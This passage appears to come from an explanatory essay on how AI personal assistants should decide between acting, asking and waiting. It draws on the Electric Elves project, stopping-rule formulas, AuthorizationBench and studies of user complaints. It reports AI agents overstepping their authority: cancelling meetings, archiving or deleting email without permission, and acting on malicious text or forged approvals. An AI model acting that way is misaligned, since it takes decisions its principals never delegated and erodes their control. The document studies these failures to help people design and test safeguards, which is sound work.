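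An assistant could instead predict each answer from earlier ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their decisions. The system was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its most confident predictions. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any record of the person's earlier decisions, and about 11 points higher with decisions from one to four earlier requests. The system is accurate enough to choose which rule to propose. But the assistant shouldn't share data without asking, because it would be wrong about one decision in seven, and because the person hasn't consented even when the prediction is right.

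People who write their own permission rules may make them far too broad. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code have written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking, and many of those rules are loose enough to allow almost anything. Some of these users probably just wanted to stop the questions. An assistant that proposes a precise rule at the right moment could spare them the questions with less risk.

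Current models are poor at finding such rules. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent helps a simulated user with everyday tasks and later has to act while she is offline. The user has preferences that she doesn't volunteer, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent can later decline a crowded party for her if it asked about this during an earlier task; otherwise it will probably accept. The test has 20 simulated users with 284 such rules between them.

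Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, got 15% to 24% of the later tasks right. Given the relevant rule, they got 83% to 97% right, so nearly all of the difficulty was in finding out the rule beforehand. Telling the models they could ask about lasting preferences made little difference, and six of the eight still asked at most about one such question every seven sessions. When the researchers required a question in every session, seven models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden rule. Neither instruction closed more than 15.5% of the gap between a model's usual score and its score when it knew the rule.

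Wu, Zou and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by choosing rules that a helpful agent wouldn't guess, and a sensible question earned no credit if the simulated user had no matching rule. A real user might volunteer some of her preferences or change them, and newer models may ask better questions. But the results suggest that telling an agent to ask more often isn't enough, and the researchers warn that an agent rewarded for asking could become intrusive.

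The woman's assistant has an easier task because it has already seen the problem several times. After she answers its question about Thursday, it could propose a rule: "If the client call is still going at 2:55, shall I tell the organiser that you'll be late? I can do this for the project review only, for all internal meetings, or just this week." She can then see what triggers the rule, what the assistant will do and how far the permission extends. The rule also deals with her lateness without letting the assistant withdraw her from anything.

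Before she agrees, the assistant should show her what the rule would have done recently. If she sees that it would have sent eight messages in the last ten weeks, including one on a day when she had already told the organiser herself, she can add an exception. The rule should have an end date, perhaps the end of the client's project, so that it doesn't keep sending messages about a call that no longer exists. If she would rather decide each week, the assistant should keep asking, but tell her roughly how many questions to expect.

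## When no answer comes and other people are waiting

Suppose the assistant asks the woman at 2:50 on Thursday whether it should tell the organiser that she'll be late. She is talking to the client and doesn't look at her phone. At three o'clock the organiser and her colleague are in the meeting room, and the assistant still has no answer. The thresholds for acting and asking were based on the assumption that she would reply. The assistant has to decide how long to wait, and what to do if she doesn't reply while other people lose time.

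### The Electric Elves

A group of researchers met this problem in 2000, when they gave themselves software assistants. *Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes the system. About a dozen agents ran day and night at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June to December. Most acted for one researcher each, and the group called these agents Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

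Each researcher's Friday agent estimated its user's location from the user's calendar and computer activity, infrared signals inside the building, and a GPS receiver attached to a handheld organiser. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday could ask whether to postpone it, cancel it or let the others start. It then passed the decision to the other researchers' agents, which told their users. The agents also held auctions to choose speakers for the weekly research meeting and ordered lunches.

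Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, say that Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether a user would attend a meeting. The user usually knew the answer but might not reply, while Friday, which could always reply, often didn't know it. If Friday wrongly announced that the user wasn't coming, the others changed their plans for nothing, and if it announced nothing, they waited.

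### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

In the first design, each Friday learned from its user with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of simple tests, such as whether the meeting has more than five people, that ends in a choice. Before each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen details of the situation and asked the user what to do. These answers trained one tree to predict the user's preferred action. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and those answers trained a second tree to predict when Friday should decide alone.

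Early tests went well. But when the second tree's output was to hand the decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room without any word. The researchers therefore had Friday follow the first tree's recommendation if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

This led to what Scerri and colleagues call dramatic failures. Milind Tambe's agent cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had learned too broad a rule from its examples. David Pynadath's agent cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to decide. Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. It had again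 generalised from too few examples, and it acted on the mistake when the time limit expired.

More training examples might eventually have corrected the rules, though Scerri and colleagues think it would have taken a very large number. The time limit had a more basic flaw. The second tree identified the decisions that users didn't trust Friday to make, yet after five minutes without an answer Friday made them anyway, having learned nothing new about what the user wanted.

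Programming agents have recently used similar time limits. The blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* describes how Anthropic's agent asked the post's author a question, got no reply for 60 seconds, picked an answer and kept working. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that the agent takes whichever option is selected on the screen when time runs out, and that users can lengthen the limit or switch it off. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of Cursor, another programming tool, complains that its agent asked up to ten questions at once and moved on before the user had finished answering. A wrong guess about code is often easy to reverse, so a short limit is easier to defend there than for a meeting with a director.

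### Asking, buying time and taking the decision back

The researchers replaced the trees with what Scerri and colleagues call a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that continues until somebody makes the decision. At each step, the agent can give the decision to the user, take it back, or change the arrangements with other people, usually by postponing the meeting. The old time limit was a very simple strategy of asking, waiting five minutes and then acting. A longer one might be to ask, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and then act. Scerri and colleagues point out that LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, made no provision for a user who didn't reply.

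Each Friday chose its steps using a *Markov decision process*, which lists the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability of every possible next situation, and a score for what happens along the way. A standard algorithm then finds the action in each situation that leads to the highest expected total score. For a single meeting, Friday distinguished about 2,800 situations by factors such as the time, the user's location, whether the user had replied and how often the meeting had already moved. It lost points for keeping people waiting, changing the original plan and interrupting the user, with a phone message counting as a bigger interruption than a box on the screen. It gained points if the meeting took place, and more if its user was there.

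In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, if the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If there is no reply by the start, it keeps waiting. If the user is still absent five minutes after the start, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. Friday treats the silence as a reason to delay before it considers anything drastic.

### When to stop waiting

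Scerri and colleagues also give a formula for the expected value of asking someone and then, if no answer has come by time *T*, deciding without them:

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) × (*Q* − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + (1 − *F*(*T*)) × (*A* − *W*(*T*))

*Q* is the value of the person's decision and *A* is the value of the agent's. *W*(*t*) is the total loss from having made no decision by time *t*. *F*(*T*) is the probability that the person has answered by time *T*, and *f*(*t*) is the corresponding probability density over answering times. The first part of the formula covers cases where the answer comes in time, and the second covers cases where the agent takes over.

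The best time to take over comes from differentiating the formula with respect to *T*. If *Q* and *A* stay constant, the terms in *W*(*T*) cancel, which leaves

EU′(*T*) = *f*(*T*) × (*Q* − *A*) − (1 − *F*(*T*)) × *W*′(*T*)

Setting this to zero and dividing by 1 − *F*(*T*) gives the stopping rule:

*W*′(*T*) = *r* × (*Q* − *A*), where *r* = *f*(*T*) / (1 − *F*(*T*))

Here *r* is the response rate, the chance per minute that someone who hasn't answered yet will answer. *W*′(*T*) is the loss from waiting one more minute. The agent should wait until that loss rises to *r* times the gap in quality between the two decisions.

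For example, suppose the woman's response rate is 0.1 a minute, so she takes ten minutes to answer on average. Her decision is worth 10 points and the assistant's is worth 4. A delay of *t* minutes subtracts 0.05*t*² points in total, because people mind the tenth minute of waiting more than the first. The loss therefore grows at 0.1*t* points a minute. Waiting one more minute brings a 10% chance of gaining 6 points, which is worth 0.6 points. The assistant should take over at six minutes, when the loss from waiting reaches 0.6 points a minute.

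Now suppose the decision is whether to cancel a meeting with a director, and the assistant's own decision is worth −20. The gap is 30 points, one more minute of waiting is worth 3, and the assistant should wait 30 minutes. The table gives the expected value of several time limits in both cases.

| When the assistant takes over | Its own decision is worth 4 | Its own decision is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
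| At once, without asking | 4.0 | −20.0 |
| After 5 minutes | 5.5 | −9.1 |
| After 6 minutes | 5.5 | −7.7 |
| After 30 minutes | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Never | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Elves' five-minute limit is almost perfect for the routine decision, but for the risky one it loses nearly ten points compared with waiting half an hour. Scerri and colleagues similarly concluded that the limit in their own system worked when Friday's judgement was about as good as the user's, but did very badly when the user's was ten times better.

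The rule depends on each minute of delay doing more harm than the last. If every minute does the same harm and the response rate is constant, nothing changes while the agent waits, so if it should wait one minute, it should wait forever. In the routine example, the agent would never take over if the harm were a steady 0.3 points a minute, and would not ask at all if it were a steady 1 point a minute.

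The harm from delay can also stop growing. If the people in the meeting room give up after 20 minutes and go back to their desks, nobody is kept waiting after that. In that case, an assistant whose own decision is worth −20 points should never take over, and waiting for the woman is worth about 4 points.

The response rate matters just as much. Friday's users took five minutes on average to answer a box on their computer screens, but about an hour to answer a message on the handheld organiser. If the woman takes an hour on average, the assistant should take over after one minute when its decision is worth 4, and after five minutes when it is worth −20. The second result is uncomfortable, since the assistant makes a decision it is bad at only because she is hard to reach. The expected value in that case is about −19, and the only good way to improve it is to find more time.

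### What postponing the meeting adds

Suppose the assistant can move the meeting from 3:00 to 3:15, so that nobody begins waiting until then. If the woman takes ten minutes to answer on average, there is a 78% chance that she will reply by 3:15. If she hasn't, the assistant faces the original problem again. Before subtracting any loss from the postponement, the expected value rises from 5.5 to 9.0 for the routine decision and from 0.5 to 7.9 for the risky one.

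Postponing is therefore worth up to 3.5 points in the first case and 7.4 in the second. If postponing inconveniences the other people by 5 points, the assistant should do it only in the second case, where it would otherwise have to make the risky decision. If she takes an hour to answer on average, postponing the meeting by an hour adds about 18 points in the risky case, before subtracting the inconvenience to the others.

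If the penalty for postponing stayed the same, an assistant that still had no answer at 3:15 would have as much reason to postpone a second or third time as it had the first time. This resembles the agent that moved one meeting almost 50 times. The penalty has to rise with each postponement because people who have rearranged their afternoon once are less willing to do it again. With a penalty of 10 points, a second postponement is no longer worthwhile in either case. The new Fridays' scoring took account of how often a meeting had already moved. It ruled out a fourth postponement and led them to prefer one long delay to several short ones.

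Scerri and colleagues show that postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. Someone at their desk will probably answer soon anyway, and someone on a long flight won't answer even with the extra time. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they calculated that asking and then acting was worth 41.9 points, and that adding a postponement raised this only to 42.05. Acting at once was worth 14.8 and waiting indefinitely −277. For a user away from the department, adding the postponement lowered the value from 31.4 to 28.0. In practice, the agents often postponed a meeting before asking anything, because the user might start walking towards the room in the meantime, a possibility the simpler formula leaves out.

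### What the new design got right and wrong

Chalupsky and colleagues report that the agents monitored 1,128 meetings and that 285 were moved, 230 by agents acting on their own and 55 by users. Scerri and colleagues count nearly 700 monitored meetings over the seven months, so the total is uncertain. Both describe agents that often acted alone and users who still stepped in regularly. The researchers sent each other far fewer emails about being late and spent less time waiting in meeting rooms.

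After the change, the agents never repeated any of the four failures. They still made mistakes, usually handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. That is a good record for a system in daily use, but the people who built the system also evaluated it, and they had no comparison group. They acknowledge that users' opinions are too subjective to show whether the agents made the best possible decisions.

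The auctions needed a much simpler program. Waiting did about the same harm every week, and bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, so one strategy suited every auction. The researchers replaced the general planning program with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then chose a speaker. In tests on the logs of three auctions, this code closed each auction at nearly the same time as the planning program did. A designer whose assistant handles only one kind of decision may also need only a well-chosen time limit.

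However, a worrying result of this scoring is that Friday could act alone even when its judgement was poor. When the researchers gave more weight to other people's time in the model, the agent at first asked its user in more situations. When they increased the weight further, it asked in fewer, because waiting for a reply would take too much of other people's time. The Fridays maximised the benefit to the whole team, which made sense in a group that had agreed to share such a system. The woman's assistant works only for her, so it should not count other people's lost time when it decides whether to act alone.

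The stopping rule also doesn't settle whether an assistant may take over at all. Friday's users could set limits. Some forbade their agents to move meetings into the lunch hour, and others required their agents to ask them in certain situations, such as when they were in the office at the time of a meeting and knew they would answer. The agents had to obey these limits even when breaking them had a higher expected value. If an agent was forbidden to enter a situation, it also had to avoid every earlier action that could lead there. Even with all ten of the users' constraints combined, the agents still had many decisions to make.

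On Thursday, the assistant's options depend on what the woman has already agreed to. If she has accepted the rule that it may tell the organiser when the client call is still going at 2:55, it can send that message without an answer from her, which gives her more time, much as a postponement would. If she has agreed to nothing, her silence at three o'clock isn't permission to withdraw her acceptance. The assistant should leave it in place and keep trying to reach her, even though the delay inconveniences other people.

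### Making use of the wait

An assistant can do other things while a question is open. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. After asking, an agent can go on looking for the answer in existing records, and withdraw the question if it finds it. For an agent with no other work left, another search is worthwhile if

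*q* × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, *η* is the burden that answering puts on the person, *w* is the penalty for each period of delay, *a* is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and *c* is the penalty for searching. If *η* and *w* are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the agent should keep looking as long as a search has more than about a 3% chance of success. Checking whether the client's call has ended takes almost no effort, so the woman's assistant should keep checking and drop its question if she is already on her way.

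Wang and colleagues also show that which question should go first can depend on what else is waiting. In one of their examples, the person should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one. Adding a third question that only the person can answer reverses that order, because the agent with the urgent question will probably find the answer itself, leaving the person free for the third. So if the woman has one free minute between calls, her assistant shouldn't automatically show her the most urgent item.

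Their model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and it never lets an agent act on a guess. It therefore applies to missing facts and to preferences that someone has written down, but not to permissions. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for teams of agents, a question still unanswered when the wait expires stays open and goes to the asking agent's supervisor, along with the original request and the evidence. A missing answer never counts as approval. A person could similarly name a deputy, such as a colleague who may decide small matters about her calendar when she can't be reached.

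### What the forecasts gave away

The Fridays had to track their users' locations to predict who would be late. They posted these locations on a web page, which the group found useful for finding each other. But users also felt that they had lost some privacy, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) looks back on such problems, including the exposure of records of where people had been and how punctual they were. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists the project under personal assistants that failed to maintain social norms.

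People could always notice a colleague's lateness, but they mostly forgot it. A stored record lets someone compare a student's punctuality with everyone else's, or see that a researcher is on time for the director and late for junior staff. The group included both students and senior researchers, who had different amounts to lose from such a record.

An assistant can reveal a forecast even if it keeps the underlying records private. If it asks for a later start every time the woman is likely to be delayed, the organiser will learn her habits from the requests. If it does so for some meetings and withdraws her from others, people can work out which meetings she values. The assistant can reveal less by telling others only what they need to plan. If she has said she expects to join at 3:15, it can tell the organiser that without giving her location or the client's name. It can also delete old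 location data once it has updated its estimate, and show her what it has kept.

### Letting the agent refuse

Tambe and colleagues also describe users who let their agents refuse requests so that they wouldn't have to do it themselves. Someone who declines to give a talk may disappoint a supervisor, but if the agent declines, the refusal looks like an administrative matter.

Email agents now offer a similar excuse. In *Blame My AI Agent* (Siegler, 2026), a technology columnist describes letting assistants from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic decide which messages he needs to see. He still writes every reply himself because he wants to know what goes out in his name, but he jokes that anyone who hasn't heard from him lately should blame the agent. Unlike the Elves' users, who hid behind a refusal, he can say that he never saw the message.

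The excuse may also change how people behave. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports research in which workers were more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes. According to ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), participants in that research felt less responsible for an AI tool's output when the tool was presented as an employee. They were also 44% more likely to pass its questionable work to a manager instead of relying on their own corrections. An assistant with a human name and a job title might therefore make the woman less careful about what it sends.

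Other people may not accept the excuse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a team's decision had a bad moral outcome, people held a human member more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was another human. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned how users see themselves rather than how observers see them. Together, the findings suggest that the woman could feel excused by her assistant's refusal while her colleague blames her fully.

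If she uses the assistant to avoid refusing people herself, it also gets less reliable evidence of what she wants. If she lets five refusals stand, she may have wanted all five, or she may have wanted to avoid five awkward conversations and would have attended if the organiser had asked her in person. People who receive a refusal from her account can't tell whether she made the decision either, so the assistant's messages should make this clear. If she has decided not to come, it can say so on her behalf. If she hasn't answered, it should say that it is still waiting to hear from her, as long as she has allowed it to write to the organiser at all.

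## Testing for overreach and for needless asking

An assistant that manages a person's calendar can fail in four ways. It can decline a meeting they wanted to attend, keep one they would gladly have dropped, ask them a question it didn't need to ask, or decline a meeting without permission after correctly guessing that they wanted it declined. A test has to count all four, because an assistant can avoid three of them completely and still be bad at the fourth.

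Suppose a test contains 100 meetings that an assistant could decline. The woman wants 80 of them declined and wants to attend the other 20. A standing rule lets the assistant decline 60 of the 80 without asking, and she has told it to ask about anything the rule doesn't cover. The last column of the table uses the earlier scores of +20 for a right decline, −180 for a wrong one and −2 for a question.

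| What the assistant does | Wrong declines | Missed chances to help | Needless questions | Right guesses without authority | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule and asks about the other 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,520 |
| Asks about every meeting | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Never declines or asks | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines every meeting | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −2,000 |
| Guesses her wishes perfectly and never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1,600 |

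The perfect guesser gets the most points, although it never asked about the 40 meetings outside the rule and declined 20 of them without permission. A designer who looked only at the total would choose it over the assistant that followed its instructions. The designer should report unauthorised actions separately, so that good guesses elsewhere can't make up for them.

### Counting actions outside the principal's authority

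AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, counts acting without authority as a failure even when the agent guesses correctly what the person wants. In their opening example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. She has lost nothing important, so the agent would pass a test that measured only harm.

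For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions the instruction didn't authorise. They began with 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and expanded them to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). The 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs.

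Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Extra reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, and configurations that completed more tasks were neither more nor less likely to overstep. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks but often did things nobody had authorised.

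The researchers also compared 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks. One version of each pair included malicious text meant to make the agent overstep, such as a direct command or a forged approval. The other included ordinary pressure, such as an expired instruction still in the agent's memory, or someone without authority saying that an action was fine. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% with ordinary pressure. A designer who tests a calendar assistant only against attacks would miss the more common problem in these pairs. The woman's old instruction to accept everything from her former manager would make a good test case.

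Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have prevented some overreach, but agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways. The user was a language model that always answered the agent and was instructed to refuse anything unauthorised, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved many such requests. AuthorizationBench also does not penalise needless questions, so a designer needs another test for those.

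Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That may be true of tasks like theirs, but it doesn't follow that the rate is the same in everyday use. Every task is derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and every task contains some pressure to overstep again. In 118 of the 286 tasks, that pressure is a malicious text, which is surely a much larger share than most people encounter. The researchers also kept the unauthorised actions technically possible, while a product might block some of them.

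If one everyday task in twenty contained a comparable pressure, and agents never overstepped in the others, they would overstep in about 1% of everyday tasks. Nobody has measured the real share of tasks that contain such pressure. The benchmark could also miss some overreach, because it counts only the actions the researchers listed in advance and limits each run to about five minutes.

### What complaints can show

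To study what users report, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to search the posts for cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect. The model found 6,623 such failures, which the researchers divided into 23 categories.

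The agent expanded the scope of its task in 498 of these failures. In 276, it did something consequential or hard to reverse without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have carried on. The largest category, with 1,017 reports, was agents that kept running without making progress.

Users complained more than three times as often about agents asking too little as about agents asking too much. That ratio may not match how often agents make each mistake, because nobody knows how many tasks the users delegated without incident, and people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated needless asking among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a five-point scale.

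The follow-up also tested whether the number of Reddit reports about a problem reflects how many people have experienced it. Participants read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Across the 23 categories, the number of reports was almost unrelated to the share of participants who had experienced the failure. Exposure of private information accounted for 163 reports, but only one of the 14 people asked about it had experienced it. Excessive flattery or apology accounted for 89 reports, and 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

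Complaints also leave out whatever users never notice. If the woman's assistant declines a meeting she had forgotten about, she can't complain unless she finds out. Participants expected the more serious failures to be harder to spot, and they included acting without asking among the failures that were both serious and hard to notice. These expectations don't measure what people had missed.

Incident databases have similar gaps. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. In one kind, an agent accessed or did more than its users understood they had delegated. All 12 kinds occurred both when people took part in every step and when agents worked largely alone. The researchers excluded cases without an actual failure or harm, and found that incident reports rarely document details such as whether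 the agent needed approval. Such a collection will therefore contain few needless questions and few unauthorised actions that turned out well.

Complaints and incidents are still a good source of test cases. A designer can rebuild each one in a test environment, as Zhang and colleagues did, and see whether the assistant repeats the mistake.

### Testing help that nobody requested

An assistant that only carried out explicit instructions could do well on AuthorizationBench and still be of little use on Thursday, when the woman needs someone to point out the clash. Testing for missed chances to help requires situations where nobody has asked for it.

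In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone with apps for email, messages, scheduling and shopping. One language model plays the user and has to move through the apps screen by screen, as a person would. The assistant sees what the user does, can read from all the apps directly, and may propose a task. For example, if the user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate writes that they are out of soap, the assistant could offer to add soap to the list. The assistant can make changes only after the user accepts a proposal.

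The test has 143 tasks. The best assistants, running Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed about 42% of them on average. Each succeeded in all four attempts on fewer than one task in five. Claude made a proposal in 12.8% of its turns, and the user accepted 78.2% of its proposals. GPT-5 made proposals in 28.1% of its turns but completed only 37.4% of the tasks. All of these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The test measures missed chances and unwelcome offers, but not overreach. Once the user accepts a proposal, the assistant works alone with full access to the apps, and none of these scores measures whether it does more than the user agreed to.

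*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents act without asking in 400 scenarios set in the simulated apps of 50 fictional people. At a chosen moment, an agent sees what has happened so far and can search the person's records. It then does nothing, draws the person's attention to something, prepares something for later, or carries out an action. Twenty people judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They accepted a response if it was useful, well timed and within the person's authority, and they accepted doing nothing if that was right.

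The table shows four of the ten models, with each figure as a share of a model's 800 responses.

| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Acted too early | Did too much | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |

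Qwen was never wrong to do nothing, but only because it did nothing in just three of its 800 responses. A designer who measured only missed chances would rank it first of the four. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in about a quarter of the cases where it did nothing, yet it had the highest overall score of all ten models. Across all the models, 61.2% of the 3,575 responses the judges rejected came too early or went too far.

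Agents could also overreach by adding to an action the person had allowed. In one scenario, the stored permission covered a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen sent exactly that, and the judge accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge rejected the message as excessive.

HALO's percentages depend on who was judging. Each response had only one judge, the judges had broadly similar backgrounds, and they were deciding on behalf of fictional people. Another group might tolerate more reminders. The test also presents each moment without the agent's earlier interventions, so it can't show how someone would feel about the tenth reminder in a week.

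### Whether a simulated user can replace a real one

Simulated users let a designer cheaply repeat the same test after every change, but the results depend on which model plays the user. Nathani and colleagues reran 50 of their scenarios with different models in that role. GPT-5-mini accepted 79.8% of the proposals from an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude accepted 49.5% of the same assistant's proposals.

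The assistants' ranking on acceptance stayed nearly the same whichever model played the user, and the Claude assistant always came first. The ranking on completed tasks did change, although the researchers say that the ranking stayed the same. Gemini 3 Flash came third of four with GPT-5-mini as the user, and first with a small Qwen model as the user.

Two other studies compared simulated users with people on customer-service tasks. One, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It found that simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users also exposed different failures than real users did, and were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

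*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the agents more favourably.

A designer therefore can't use simulated users to find out how many questions people will tolerate or how often they will accept help. Simulation is good for finding obvious faults and checking that a new version hasn't brought back an old one. Before release, the designer should repeat at least some of the tests with real people, preferably using their own calendars and over several weeks, because someone who willingly answers three questions on the first day may be approving them without reading them by the twentieth.

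### A lost instruction and a presumptuous guess

Tests can also mislead when they are smaller than the real job. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher, had an OpenClaw agent that behaved well on a small test inbox but began deleting her real email in February 2026. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, from Windows Central, reports that she had told it "don't action until I tell you to". She says it lost that instruction while compressing the text of her much larger main inbox, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

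Accounts of the damage differ slightly. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

If Yue is right, the agent had lost her instruction, rather than remembering it and deciding that she would approve anyway. That would be a memory failure, and a better forecast of her wishes wouldn't have fixed it.

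But losing the words about waiting doesn't fully explain the deletions. Yue had asked only for suggestions. If the agent kept that request and lost the rest, it still had no authority to delete anything, and it must have assumed she wanted its suggestions carried out. If it lost the whole request, it may have been following a vaguer summary, such as a note to clean up the inbox. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one, but said she hadn't worked that part out.

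A developer could investigate such a case by checking a log of the exact text the model received just before the first deletion. If her instruction was missing, the memory system failed; otherwise, the model did not follow it. The developer could also restore the missing words and rerun that step several times to see whether the deletions stop.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. It admitted breaking her instruction, said it had saved the rule to memory and promised it wouldn't happen again. But an agent can lose or ignore a saved rule too. A separate program could block every deletion until she approves it. That would work in either case, because the program doesn't rely on the model's memory or judgement.

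The test inbox was too small to make the agent compress anything, so weeks of good behaviour there were weak evidence of how it would behave in the main one. If an assistant will manage 20,000 messages, its designer should test it on 20,000 messages, with the important instruction given at the beginning.

### Reviewing an assistant's logs

Benchmarks can't measure how often a particular assistant oversteps with its own users, so someone has to review what it did. The assistant's log should record the text the model received, its forecast, the permission it relied on, any question and answer, and the action it took. It should also record decisions to do nothing, because otherwise reviewers can't see when the assistant missed a chance to act. These logs will contain private messages, so reviewers need the principal's consent to read them.

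A reviewer can then work through this list:

1. Draw a random sample of the actions the assistant took without asking. Investigate complaints and reversed actions as well, but leave them out when calculating the rate of mistakes.
2. Find the words or the standing rule that authorised each action, before looking at how it turned out. If there are none, count the action as overreach even if the principal was pleased with it.
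3. Give unclear cases to a second reviewer. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asked an agent to send someone the dates of her shows, and it added the venues and ticket types. A human annotator called this overreach, but the language model acting as judge didn't.
4. Check whether the model still had the relevant instruction when it acted. This separates lost instructions from presumptuous guesses.
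5. Ask the principal whether she wanted the action. Her later behaviour can't settle this, since she will always miss a meeting that the assistant has declined for her.
6. Draw a separate sample of the assistant's questions. Count a question as needless if a standing rule already gave permission or the calendar already contained the answer. A "yes" from the principal doesn't make a question needless, because she might have said no.
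7. Draw another sample of occasions when the assistant did nothing, and ask the principal whether she would have wanted help.
8. Look at sequences of actions too. The Electric Elves agent that postponed one meeting almost 50 times was following its rule at every step.

The first sample has to be large enough to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose the assistant takes a wrong action 1% of the time, which is close to the one in ninety that the earlier threshold allowed. The chance that *n* random actions include no mistake is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to fall to 5% or less:

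0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The reviewer therefore needs 299 actions. A quick approximation is to divide three by the rate, which gives 300.

All 299 have to be actions the assistant took without asking. If such actions make up a tenth of the log, a random sample of 299 entries will contain only about 30 of them, and the chance of finding a mistake drops to 26%.

Reviewers also miss some wrong actions. The language model that Mittal and colleagues used to search Reddit found, on average, 66% of the failures that human annotators identified in a test sample. A reviewer who recognised the same share of wrong actions would need to look at 453 actions.

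If the reviewer finds no mistakes in 299 actions, and would have recognised any that were there, the designer can be 95% confident that the mistake rate is below 1%. That may not be good enough for a product that takes 100,000 unprompted actions a day, because it could still make nearly 1,000 mistakes a day.

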